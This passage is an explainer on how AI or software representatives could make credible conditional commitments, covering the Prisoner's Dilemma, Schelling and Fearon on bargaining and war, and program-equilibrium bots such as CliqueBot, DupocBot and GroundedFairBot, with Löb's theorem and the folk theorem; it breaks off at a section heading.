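# Commitment Through AI Representatives: When Delegation Lets People Cooperate

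## Why do people who would all gain from cooperating fail to, and what could an AI representative change?

Commitment through AI representatives is a proposed way to get people to cooperate when they have good reason to distrust one another's promises. Each person or organisation with something at stake (the *principal*) hands a decision to an AI system or a program (the *representative*), which deals with the other parties on the principal's behalf. If the others can check how the representative will behave, they may believe a promise that they would not believe from the principal. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. It also draws on much older work on bargaining and war.

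### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game, is the standard illustration of failed cooperation. Suppose Alice and Bob fish the same lake. Each can cooperate, by keeping to a modest catch, or defect, by taking as much as the nets will hold. They choose at the same time, they play once, and neither can punish the other afterwards. The numbers below are their payoffs, with Alice's first, and each player prefers a higher payoff.

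| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 2, 2 | -1, 3 |
| **Alice defects** | 3, -1 | 0, 0 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Bob defects, she gets 0 by defecting and -1 by cooperating. She does better by defecting in either case, so cooperation is a *dominated action*, meaning that some other action gives the player more whatever the other players do. The same is true for Bob, so both defect and get 0 when they could each have had 2.

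A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player would gain by changing only their own choice. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) credits the mathematician John Nash with proposing it in 1951 as a general solution for games. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the table, because a player gets 3 rather than 2 by defecting when the other cooperates, and 0 rather than -1 by defecting when the other defects. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Going from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement, but neither player can bring it about alone.

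The game is named after a story about two prisoners that the mathematician Albert Tucker told in a lecture at Stanford. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa thought that economists had probably understood the underlying point well before 1950. In Raiffa's informal experiments, neither trained nor untrained subjects behaved quite as the theory would predict. The table describes players who care only about their own payoffs and reason without error, which isn't true of many people. But people are tempted enough to defect that the problem needs a solution that doesn't rely on good character.

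### Promises, and promises that bind

Suppose Alice tells Bob beforehand that she will cooperate. The payoffs in the table stay the same. Bob still does better by defecting whether or not he believes her, and if she does cooperate, he gets 3. Alice also still gains by breaking her word. Game theorists call an announcement like this *cheap talk* because making it doesn't affect the payoffs and it binds nobody.

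Cheap talk fails when a speaker would want the listener to believe the announcement whether or not it was true. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) considers a state deciding how much to take from a rival without knowing how willing the rival is to fight. Suppose the rival can first announce, without penalty, what it would fight over. Whatever the truth, the rival does best with the announcement that leads the first state to take the least, so the first state learns nothing from it and takes as much as it would have anyway. This result covers equilibria in which the first state does not pick its demand at random. Fearon's historical example is July 1914, when German leaders, whose foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg," gave little weight to Russian warnings over Serbia.

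Talk can sometimes help. Fearon also considers two states that would each attack only if they expected the other to, and he finds it far-fetched that only two states would fail to talk their way out of that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, each player wants to defect even when certain that the other will cooperate, so reassurance doesn't remove the incentive to defect.

Alice needs something stronger than talk. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action, so that going back on it is either impossible or carries a penalty. The commitment is credible when others believe that the person will follow through. A *commitment device* is anything that binds its user in this way and lets others see that it does.

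Alice should not bind herself to cooperate no matter what. Bob would see that she cannot retaliate, so he would defect and get 3, while she would get -1, less than she would have had with no commitment at all. Hammond and colleagues give the light-hearted example of Red Lobster's "Endless Shrimp" deal, an inflexible offer that others could exploit and that some have blamed for the restaurant chain's bankruptcy.

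A *conditional commitment* works better. It makes one party's action depend on what the other party has committed to or, in the simplest case, on what the other party does. Alice binds herself to the rule "I cooperate if and only if you do", shows Bob that she cannot break it, and lets him move first. Bob now gets 2 if he cooperates and 0 if he defects, so he cooperates out of self-interest, and Alice gets 2 as well. If Bob defected, Alice would want to defect anyway, so that part of the rule is easy to keep. The hard part is cooperating after Bob has cooperated, because she could then take 3 instead of 2, and Bob has to be sure that she won't.

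If Alice and Bob must move at the same time, both need to make binding promises. But if each promises "I will if you will," each might be left waiting for the other. Programs that can read each other's code offer one way to avoid this.

People already make some conditional commitments in everyday life. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, for example, backers pay only if enough others pledge for the project to reach its target. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites this arrangement, called an assurance contract, and suggests that AI agents could use similar devices to agree to avoid risky activities as long as others do too.

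### Schelling on the power to bind oneself

Decades earlier, the economist Thomas Schelling had made self-binding a central topic in bargaining theory. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. In his main example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying he will go no higher achieves little, because the seller knows what the house is worth to him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, which is more than his $20,000 limit, so he would walk away. The seller can see this and has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

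The bet works only if it is irrevocable and the seller can see it. Schelling also noticed that the commitment is weak if the third party is willing to cancel the bet for money. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and the third party has reason to accept, since otherwise the sale goes through at $16,000 and the bet pays nothing.

Schelling also discussed bargaining through an agent, which is close to the modern proposal. A principal can give an agent instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, and let the other side see both the instructions and how hard they are to change. For example, the principal can send a messenger whom nobody can reach before the deadline. An agent may also have its own incentives. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later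 cases.

The house buyer gains what the seller loses, whereas two people who fish a lake sensibly both gain. The game of Chicken shows how closely related these two uses of commitment are. Alice and Bob drive straight at each other, and each can swerve or dare (keep driving straight).

| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Alice dares** | 5, 1 | -9, -9 |

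Neither action is dominated this time. Daring is best against a driver who swerves, and swerving is best against a driver who dares. The game therefore has two rival equilibria, one in which Alice dares and Bob swerves and one with the roles reversed, and each driver prefers a different one. (There is a third, in which each driver dares at random one time in six, and they crash about once in 36 games.)

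Now suppose Alice throws her steering wheel out of the window where Bob can see. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* uses this example to explain commitment mechanisms. Bob gets 1 if he swerves and -9 if they crash, so he swerves and Alice gets 5. Schelling compared this manoeuvre to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", because Alice has given up her ability to prevent the accident and left the decision to Bob. If Bob throws out his wheel at the same moment, both get -9. Schelling described the same danger when bargainers send binding offers by post and their letters cross.

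Alice could instead commit to swerve if and only if Bob does. Bob would then get 3 by swerving and -9 by daring, so both would swerve. This commitment requires Alice to swerve if Bob swerves, although daring would give her 5, and to crash into him if he dares, although swerving would give her 1. Schelling, analysing a related game, observed that such a commitment is both a promise and a threat. Alice gets 3 this way but 5 by throwing out the wheel, so a purely selfish Alice who can commit first has no reason to pick the fairer rule.

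### Bargains that nobody can guarantee

Two people can both want a deal and still fail to make it because one of them can't make a binding promise. Schelling noted that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. A company that couldn't be sued would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because no one could hold it to its promises. He also described a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, and a prisoner who would gladly promise silence, but they may search desperately for a way to make that promise binding and not find one.

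Common interest and conflict usually come mixed like this. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, which reprints the essay, Schelling (1960) says that strategy concerns "partners who distrust or disagree with each other" as well as enemies. Fearon applied this idea to war. Fighting destroys lives and property, so some peaceful division of whatever is in dispute should leave both sides better off than fighting for it. Fearon gave two reasons why rational leaders still fight. One is that states hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, the problem discussed earlier in connection with cheap talk. The other is that states can know everything about each other and still be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

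He illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Both would gain from agreeing to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff neither can guarantee that he will. Repeated dealings don't solve the problem, because a man shot in the back can't retaliate in the next round.

The same trouble can arise between states when attacking first confers a large advantage. Suppose the disputed prize is worth 1, war costs each side 0.1, and whichever side attacks first wins with probability 0.7. A surprise attack is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to either state. Each will keep the peace only if peace gives it at least 0.6, and no division of the prize can give both that much. Yet both would prefer an even split, worth 0.5, to a war in which they attack together with equal chances, worth 0.4. More generally, Fearon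 shows that no peaceful division is stable when striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war.

Fearon doubted that this extreme case explains many wars. He noted that even in 1914, leaders did not reason that someone was bound to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He thought first-strike advantages more often do harm by narrowing the range of workable deals. He put more weight on preventive war, in which a declining state fights a rising one while it still can. Both could gain from a lasting settlement, but the declining state may fight because the rising state cannot bind itself not to demand more once it is stronger. Powell (2006) extended the argument to disputes over things that seem impossible to divide, which he thinks are really commitment problems too.

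### Delegating to a representative

The gunslingers need a sheriff, and often there isn't one. An AI representative might supply some of what the sheriff would have supplied, by building the promise into the thing that acts. Delegation of this kind has three steps:

1. Each principal chooses a representative, which settles how it will respond to the others.
2. The representatives, or the principals themselves, inspect one another.
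3. The representatives act, and the principals receive the results.

On the lake, Alice would choose a representative that keeps to the modest catch if and only if Bob's side does. Bob or his representative would examine it and find that overfishing can no longer earn him 3. Alice is as selfish as before, but she now makes her decision at the first step, when she benefits from showing Bob that she is willing to cooperate, and she cannot change it at the third, when she would be tempted to cheat.

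The commitment holds only if she cannot undo it. Chan and colleagues point out that if a commitment consists of changes to an agent's internal weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour), the user could escape it by shutting the agent down. She could also swap in a different agent after the inspection. Schelling's house seller, in buying off the third party, was looking for a similar way to undo a commitment.

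An AI system may have some advantages over a lawyer or a messenger in making commitments. Hammond and colleagues suggest that autonomous agents might themselves serve as commitment devices, because they can carry out actions that depend on complicated conditions. An AI system could also commit to erasing private information it has received, such as a trade secret, which a human negotiator cannot forget at will. And the other side could in principle read the software or run it on trial inputs before relying on it, which is not possible with a lawyer's mind.

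### Two ways to check a promise

*Verification in advance* means checking, before a representative acts, that it is bound to act as promised. With escrow, for example, a seller confirms before shipping the goods that an agent holds the buyer's money and will release it on delivery, so she doesn't need to judge whether the buyer is honest.

*Verification afterwards* means detecting from someone's conduct that they broke a promise, so that the others can punish the breach. For example, a landlord takes a deposit and checks the flat for damage when the tenant leaves a year later. The landlord can't predict how the tenant will behave, but the tenant knows that the inspection is coming. Hammond and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI agents between monitoring and reputation systems, which show what an agent has done, and reading its code or simulating it, which may help predict what it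 will do.

Checking afterwards requires less technology, but it works only if someone can observe the breach. Schelling listed many promises for which nobody can, such as a vote sold in a secret ballot. Parties often rely on something they can observe instead, as when an employer who cannot measure a salesman's effort pays commission on sales. The injured party must also survive the betrayal and be able to punish it, so checking afterwards would not help the gunslingers. For large one-off deals, Schelling suggested splitting the exchange into small steps. Two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does can pay in small alternating instalments, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment.

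Checking in advance avoids those conditions, but it requires understanding the representative. Leskelä is doubtful about how far that will be possible. Early writers on AI often imagined systems with code that other systems could read, but the methods behind recent progress produce large, untidy networks that may be as hard to interpret as brains. She suggests that humans, who share an evolutionary history of living in groups, could be better at showing one another honest intentions than AI systems trained separately and by different methods. As an alternative, she explores using a far more capable arbitrator to examine each party's intentions before a deal, though running it might cost more than the deals are worth. The formal theory starts from the easiest case, in which each representative is a program that the other can read in full.

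## How can two representatives that read each other's code cooperate?

Suppose Alice and Bob each hand the fishing decision to a computer program. They write the programs separately and submit them at the same time. Each program then receives the other's *source code* (the text that a programmer writes) and outputs one action, cooperate or defect. The payoffs are the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma above.

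Game theorists call this a *program game*, because Alice and Bob now choose programs instead of actions. If Alice submits program p and Bob submits program q, Alice's side plays p(q), the output of p when it reads q, and Bob's side plays q(p). A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that neither principal would gain by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea under this name in 2004, but Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 had already found a program that cooperates in this setting (Oesterheld 2022, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*).

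Software representatives can literally read each other's code. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld imagines a charity that publishes the code of the AI system it uses to decide how much to give to other charities.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium when Alice and Bob submit programs. If Bob's program defects whatever it reads, Alice can do no better than submit one that always defects too. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that any equilibrium in which nobody randomizes remains an equilibrium when the principals submit programs that always take their equilibrium actions. Letting the programs read each other's code can add a cooperative equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee that Alice and Bob will reach it.

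### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The program that McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz each described compares two texts. It is often called CliqueBot.

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if the opponent's code is identical to mine: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

Suppose Bob submits CliqueBot. If Alice submits the same text, both programs cooperate and she gets 2. If she submits anything else, Bob's program defects, and she gets 0 if her program defects or -1 if it cooperates. She can't get the 3 that the original game gives for defecting against a cooperator, because CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which also cooperate. The same is true for Bob if Alice submits CliqueBot, so two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium.

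CliqueBot needs its own text for the comparison, but it can't quote itself in full, because the quotation would have to be as long as the program that contains it. Programmers solve this with a *quine*, a program that reproduces its own text. Alternatively, the game can be set up so that each program receives its own code along with its opponent's.

The case for CliqueBot resembles an older argument for cooperating, which Douglas Hofstadter called "superrationality". If Alice and Bob are equally rational and face the same problem, they should reach the same answer, so each should choose the option that is better if both choose it. Whether people can rely on this argument is disputed, since Alice may not know how similarly Bob thinks, but two programs can at least check whether they are identical by reading each other's code.

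Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves defect even when the differences are trivial. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that a single changed comment (a note in the code that has no effect when it runs) makes two such programs defect against each other. A version written in C++ would defect against one written in Python. Oesterheld told Filan that an extra space is enough, as is writing "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate" instead of "if they are the same, cooperate, else defect".

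Alice and Bob could agree beforehand to use the same program text, which might be enough for a decision as simple as theirs. Agreeing on a text is much harder when people write their programs years apart, or when the programs have many other things to do. Alternatively, each program could carry a list of programs it will cooperate with. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that someone must then work out in advance which programs belong on the list, including which ones would cooperate with a program that carries such a list.

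Looser comparisons of text have a different weakness, which is that a program can pass them and still defect. In an early tournament of programs that could read each other's code, many entries checked whether their opponent's code contained a particular word. Oesterheld recalled to Filan that the winner contained the words these entries looked for and defected anyway.

### Cooperating when there is a proof

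A more flexible program would respond to what the opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. Barasz and colleagues propose FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. A proof is a series of steps that a computer can check, starting from the axioms of a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs as numbers, so some theorems about numbers are also theorems about what a program will output.

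No real program can do exactly what FairBot does, because no procedure can tell for every statement whether a proof exists. Critch therefore limited the length of the proof. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls the limited version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It is also called DupocBot.

```
DupocBot(opponent), with length limit k:
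    check every possible proof of at most k characters
    if one proves "the opponent cooperates with me": cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

DupocBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it finds a short proof that the program will cooperate. It finds no such proof for a program that always defects, so it defects. No opponent can exploit DupocBot if the proof system is *sound*, meaning it proves only true statements, because DupocBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent cooperates.

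Two DupocBots cooperate with each other, as long as k is large enough. This is surprising because each cooperates only after proving that the other will, and neither has any instruction to go first. Alice's program seems to need to prove that Bob's program proves that Alice's program proves, and so on, until the search reaches its limit and both defect. Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two programs would do, giving them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% predicted defection.

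#### Löb's theorem

The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic that applies to any formal system containing Peano arithmetic. For any statement P, if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

A sound system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. This is surprising, because it seems that a trustworthy system should be able to prove it for every P. Critch illustrates the problem with the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is false. If the system could still prove "if the Riemann Hypothesis is provable, then it is true", then by Löb's theorem it could also prove the Riemann Hypothesis, which is false, so the system would not be sound.

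For two DupocBots, however, the self-trust statement follows from their code. Let A be "Alice's program cooperates with Bob's" and B be "Bob's program cooperates with Alice's". The argument below ignores the limit on length.

1. If B is provable, Alice's program finds the proof and cooperates, so A is true. Anyone can see this by reading her program.
2. If A is provable, B is true, for the same reason.
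3. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable, so by the first two steps both are true.
4. The system can prove step 3, because it follows from the text of the two programs. This is the statement "if 'A and B' is provable, then 'A and B' is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "A and B". The programs find the proof, and both cooperate.

The last step follows from Löb's theorem, and Critch and colleagues sketch the theorem's proof for this case. The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S is provable, then both programs cooperate." Logicians have a standard technique for constructing such sentences.

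1. Suppose S is provable. A computer can check a proof, so the system can also prove that S is provable. Putting this together with S itself gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, they find it and cooperate.
3. So if S is provable, both programs cooperate. But this is exactly the sentence S, and we have now proved it.
4. Since S is provable, and S is true, both programs cooperate.

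There is no endless regress, because neither program runs the other or waits for it. Each searches for a proof of cooperation, which is a finite piece of text, and by the argument above, this proof exists. Its existence rules out mutual defection, which would otherwise be consistent, since both programs would defect if there were no proof to find.

When the bots can only search for proofs up to a length limit k, the proof must also fit within that limit. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which guarantees that two DupocBots cooperate for every k above some threshold.

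#### Why deviating from DupocBot doesn't pay

Suppose Bob submits DupocBot. If Alice's program defects against it, there is no proof that her program cooperates, so Bob's program defects and she gets 0. If her program cooperates, she gets 2 when Bob's program finds a proof that it does, and -1 otherwise. Alice can therefore get at most 2, which she gets by also submitting DupocBot, so two DupocBots are a program equilibrium.

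Differences in comments or programming language no longer prevent cooperation. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different formal systems, as long as the systems have enough in common. Critch and colleagues also describe a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Two of these programs cooperate, by a similar argument from Löb's theorem, rather than getting stuck waiting for each other like two people who each promise "I will if you will". The program also cooperates with DupocBot.

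FairBot and DupocBot get 2 against a program that always cooperates, when they could get 3 by defecting. To address this, Barasz and colleagues designed a variant, PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes, but proving this takes an extra axiom. FairBot defects only if its search for a proof finds nothing, and in an inconsistent system every statement has a proof. PrudentBot therefore has to assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

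### Why giving the benefit of the doubt can fail

CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") is DupocBot with the words "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout. It looks friendlier because it cooperates by default.

```
CupodBot(opponent), with length limit k:
    check every possible proof of at most k characters
    if one proves "the opponent defects against me": defect
    otherwise: cooperate
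```

CupodBot never exploits its opponent, because it defects only when it has proved that the opponent defects too. But it can be exploited by an opponent whose defection it can't prove within its limit on proof length. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof doesn't fit. A limit of a billion characters, which Critch and colleagues put at around 200,000 pages, is more than enough for that proof.

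For large k, two CupodBots defect against each other, though most people would expect them to cooperate. The argument is the one for DupocBot with "defect" in place of "cooperate": if it is provable that both defect, both find the proof and defect, so by Löb's theorem it is provable that both defect. Alice and Bob get 0 each with the trusting CupodBots and 2 each with the suspicious DupocBots. The result depends on which action needs a proof, because Löb's theorem supplies a proof of whichever outcome would follow from being provable.

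Critch and colleagues suggest that two human institutions may cooperate mainly because they know little about each other, while each is ready to defect if it learns that the other will defect. Becoming more transparent could then trigger the defection that each feared. They suggest that institutions first adopt policies like DupocBot's, so that each cooperates when it has evidence that the other will. Two such institutions could inspect each other and sign a joint statement that both will cooperate. The statement would not be a contract, and it would be true only because each cooperates once it knows the other will. This is an analogy and not a theorem, since an organisation's culture is much less exact than a proof search and staff can change their minds after the inspection.

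#### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperated, but could not prove it. Symmetry alone doesn't prove it, because swapping the two actions in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues avoided this problem by specifying a proof system whose axioms treat the two actions alike. In this system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

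DupocBot searches for a proof of "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot". Swapping cooperation and defection also swaps the programs' names, which turns this statement into "DupocBot defects against CupodBot", the one CupodBot searches for a proof of. So either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that CupodBot cooperates, which is impossible in a sound proof system. Both searches therefore fail, so by default DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. DupocBot's principal gets 3 and CupodBot's gets -1.

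The result holds for every limit k. The researchers also checked it in Lean, software in which a small core program verifies each step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the formalisation's roughly 159,000 lines, but since Lean checks them all, readers mainly have to trust the definitions. The theorem depends on the symmetric proof system, so strictly speaking the conjecture remains open for systems that label the two actions differently.

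DupocBot defects against CupodBot even though CupodBot cooperates. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove, within its limit, that the other program will cooperate, and CupodBot cooperates only because its own proof search fails. Proving that a search fails can take a longer proof than the search itself allows. Duclaux and colleagues describe another program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot and also reaches this decision through a failed search. Whether DupocBot would cooperate with that program depends on an unsolved problem about how long such proofs must be.

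### Running the other program

Bob's program could avoid proofs by running Alice's program and copying whatever it does. But if hers does the same, each runs the other and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) fixes this by adding a little randomness. Its program is called the ε-grounded FairBot, where ε (epsilon) is a probability that the program's author chooses.

```
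GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε: cooperate
    otherwise: run the opponent on my code and copy its action
```

Suppose both principals submit this program with ε = 0.1. Alice's program has a one-in-ten chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it runs Bob's program, which has the same chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise runs Alice's program again. Eventually one of these calls cooperates without running the other program. Each earlier call then copies the action of the call it made, so Alice's original program cooperates too. Bob's original program starts a separate chain of calls and cooperates for the same reason.

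The chain stops at each call with probability ε, so it has exactly n calls with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ε. The average number of calls is 1/ε, which is ten when ε = 0.1.

Oesterheld compares GroundedFairBot to *tit for tat*, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. GroundedFairBot does something similar in a game played only once, using simulated calls in place of earlier rounds.

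Suppose Alice submits a program that always defects. Bob's program cooperates with probability ε. Otherwise it runs hers, which defects, so it defects too. Alice gets 3 with probability ε and 0 the rest of the time, an average of 3ε. Cooperating would have given her 2. She gains nothing by defecting as long as 3ε ≤ 2, so ε can be at most 2/3.

She might try defecting only some of the time. Say her program defects with probability d when it reads Bob's. The copy that Bob's program runs gets the same input as the real one and can't tell that it is a simulation, so it also defects with probability d. Bob's program therefore cooperates with probability 1 − (1 − ε)d. In our table, Alice gains 3 whenever Bob's side cooperates and gives up 1 whenever hers does, so her average payoff is

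3[1 − (1 − ε)d] − (1 − d) = 2 − (2 − 3ε)d.

If ε is below 2/3, any defection lowers Alice's payoff, so her best choice is d = 0. Oesterheld states the same bound for a table with every payoff 1 higher, and adds that only one of the two programs needs a positive ε. If Bob's program has one, Alice's can run his and copy the result.

Choosing ε involves a trade-off. A small ε makes the chains longer, and a large one gives more away to defectors.

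| ε | Average calls in a chain | Alice's payoff if she always defects | Bob's payoff if she always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.03 | -0.01 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.3 | -0.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | -0.5 |
| 2/3 | 1.5 | 2 | -0.67 |

Unlike DupocBot, then, GroundedFairBot can lose to a defector, but its author can make the expected loss as small as the computing budget allows.

### More than two parties

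If a third fisher, Carol, joins the lake, each GroundedFairBot has to run both of the other programs. Each call then leads to 2(1 − ε) further calls on average. With ε = 0.1 this is 1.8, so the simulations can multiply without end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call this a "hydra of simulations".

Having each program run only one of the others, picked at random, solves the problem in some games. It fails when a program has to identify which of the others to punish. If Alice's program runs Bob's and Bob's defects, the defection may be unprovoked, or it may be retaliation because Bob's program ran Carol's and Carol's defected.

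Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and treats the count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. If the count is zero, it acts as it would in a first round. Otherwise it runs every program, including itself, on the same sequence with some of the first numbers removed, to work out what each would have done in each earlier round. It then responds to the whole history, so its response can depend on who defected first. Each simulated program is in an earlier round than the program that runs it, so the process has to stop.

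The number of simulations still grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and for small ε the expected running time is infinite even though the programs are certain to finish. But most of the simulations are duplicates. If the programs store and reuse each result, the expected time becomes finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε, provided that their rules for responding to the history are quick to compute.

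If each program has its own private random numbers, cooperation is harder to protect. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off with the gold gets 14, unless both of the others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose the first pirate's program defects three times in four, with all its simulated copies within a run acting alike. The other two programs each detect a defection in at most three runs out of four, independently of each other. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so in only 9 runs out of 16. The first pirate then averages 10.75, more than the 10 he would get by cooperating. If the others defect instead, he still averages about 10.66.

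With shared random numbers, the programs can coordinate the punishment, and cooperation among the pirates becomes an equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared random numbers, no program that simulates the others can support every agreement that programs comparing texts can. But private random numbers are enough in games where each party's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each party's action, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma table used here.

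### Which method suits which representatives?

The three methods ask for different things from the other side's code.

| | Comparing texts | Searching for a proof | Running the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What can break cooperation** | Any difference in the text | Cooperation that is too hard to prove | More than two parties, without the changes above |
| **Cost** | One comparison | Up to exponential in the length of the proof | About 1/ε calls for two parties |
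| **What the other side must provide** | The agreed text | Code clear enough to reason about | Code that runs |

The main practical objection to using proofs is that finding them can take too long. DupocBot as written tries every possible string of characters in alphabetical order, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theory doesn't depend on the order. If the programs happened to try the proof of their own cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that two DupocBots with a cleverer search could run on an ordinary computer, but leave it to others to build them. Four years later, Duclaux and colleagues still work out what their programs would do by proving theorems about them, because running the searches is impractical.

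Legibility is probably the more serious obstacle, since most modern AI systems are neural networks. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe their weights as incomprehensible to other agents, and note that no general method can verify what an arbitrary program will do. DupocBot would defect against a neural network representative, even a perfectly cooperative one. GroundedFairBot only needs to run the other representative, which is why Cooper and colleagues consider simulation more practical. Comparing texts also works on neural networks if both principals agree to use exact copies of one system, which is easier to arrange for software than for people.

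Alice's and Bob's representatives can cooperate even if they use different methods. Oesterheld shows that DupocBot and GroundedFairBot cooperate with each other. GroundedFairBot either cooperates at once or copies DupocBot, so it cooperates whenever DupocBot does, and Löb's theorem applies much as it does to two DupocBots. PrudentBot also cooperates with them if its test allows for the small chance that GroundedFairBot cooperates with a defector. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. The designers of the first three programs did not write them to match, so their cooperation is fairly strong evidence that proofs and simulation are robust in a way that comparing texts is not.

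But nobody has yet formally defined "robust". Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist who saw the work at a conference found the lack of a definition strange. Defining it is hard partly because it is unclear which differences a representative should tolerate. If Alice's program cooperates 95% of the time, GroundedFairBot cooperates slightly more than 95% of the time. It is hard to say whether Bob should want a harsher response, and in games with several ways of cooperating, the answer may depend on the game.

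## Which agreements can conditional commitments support?

The programs described so far support one agreement, in which Alice and Bob both keep to the modest catch. Similar programs can support many others. Suppose Alice always keeps to the modest catch but Bob does so only half the time. Alice then averages 0.5 and Bob 2.5. She may resent this, but if Bob's program always overfishes unless she accepts, she does better by accepting.

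Game theorists know exactly which agreements can be equilibria in this way. They call the result a *folk theorem*, after an older result that people who meet repeatedly can sustain almost any agreement by threatening to punish cheats later. The older result got its name because game theorists treated it as common knowledge before anyone published a proof. Conditional commitments support the same range of agreements in a game played only once, because a program can punish a deviation in the same move.

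### The folk theorem and its proof

The theorem uses two conditions. A pair of payoffs is *feasible* if some combination of actions, possibly randomized, produces it. It is *individually rational* if each player gets at least as much as they can guarantee themselves, whatever the other does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice can guarantee herself 0 by defecting, and Bob can keep her from getting more by defecting too.

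*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) proved that a program equilibrium can produce any feasible, individually rational payoffs, as long as the players don't need to coordinate their random choices. The proof extends the idea behind CliqueBot. Both principals submit the same text, which lists each side's part of the agreement and a punishment for each side.

```
AgreementBot(opponent):
    if the opponent's code is identical to mine: play my part of the agreement
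    otherwise: play the action that holds the opponent to the lowest payoff
```

1. If Alice and Bob both submit AgreementBot, each gets the agreed payoff.
2. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program punishes hers, and she gets at most what she could have secured on her own.
3. The agreed payoff is at least that high, so she gains nothing by switching. The same is true for Bob.

No equilibrium can give Alice less than she can guarantee herself, because she could always submit a program that ignores Bob's code and plays the strategy that guarantees her that amount. With more than two principals, each program punishes whoever submitted a different text. The programs don't need a good response to two deviators at once, because an equilibrium only requires that nobody would gain by switching alone.

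Cooper and colleagues call these equilibria "very brittle" because, like CliqueBot, they depend on the programs being exact copies. Programs that simulate each other avoid this weakness and can support many of the same agreements.

### The range of agreements on the lake

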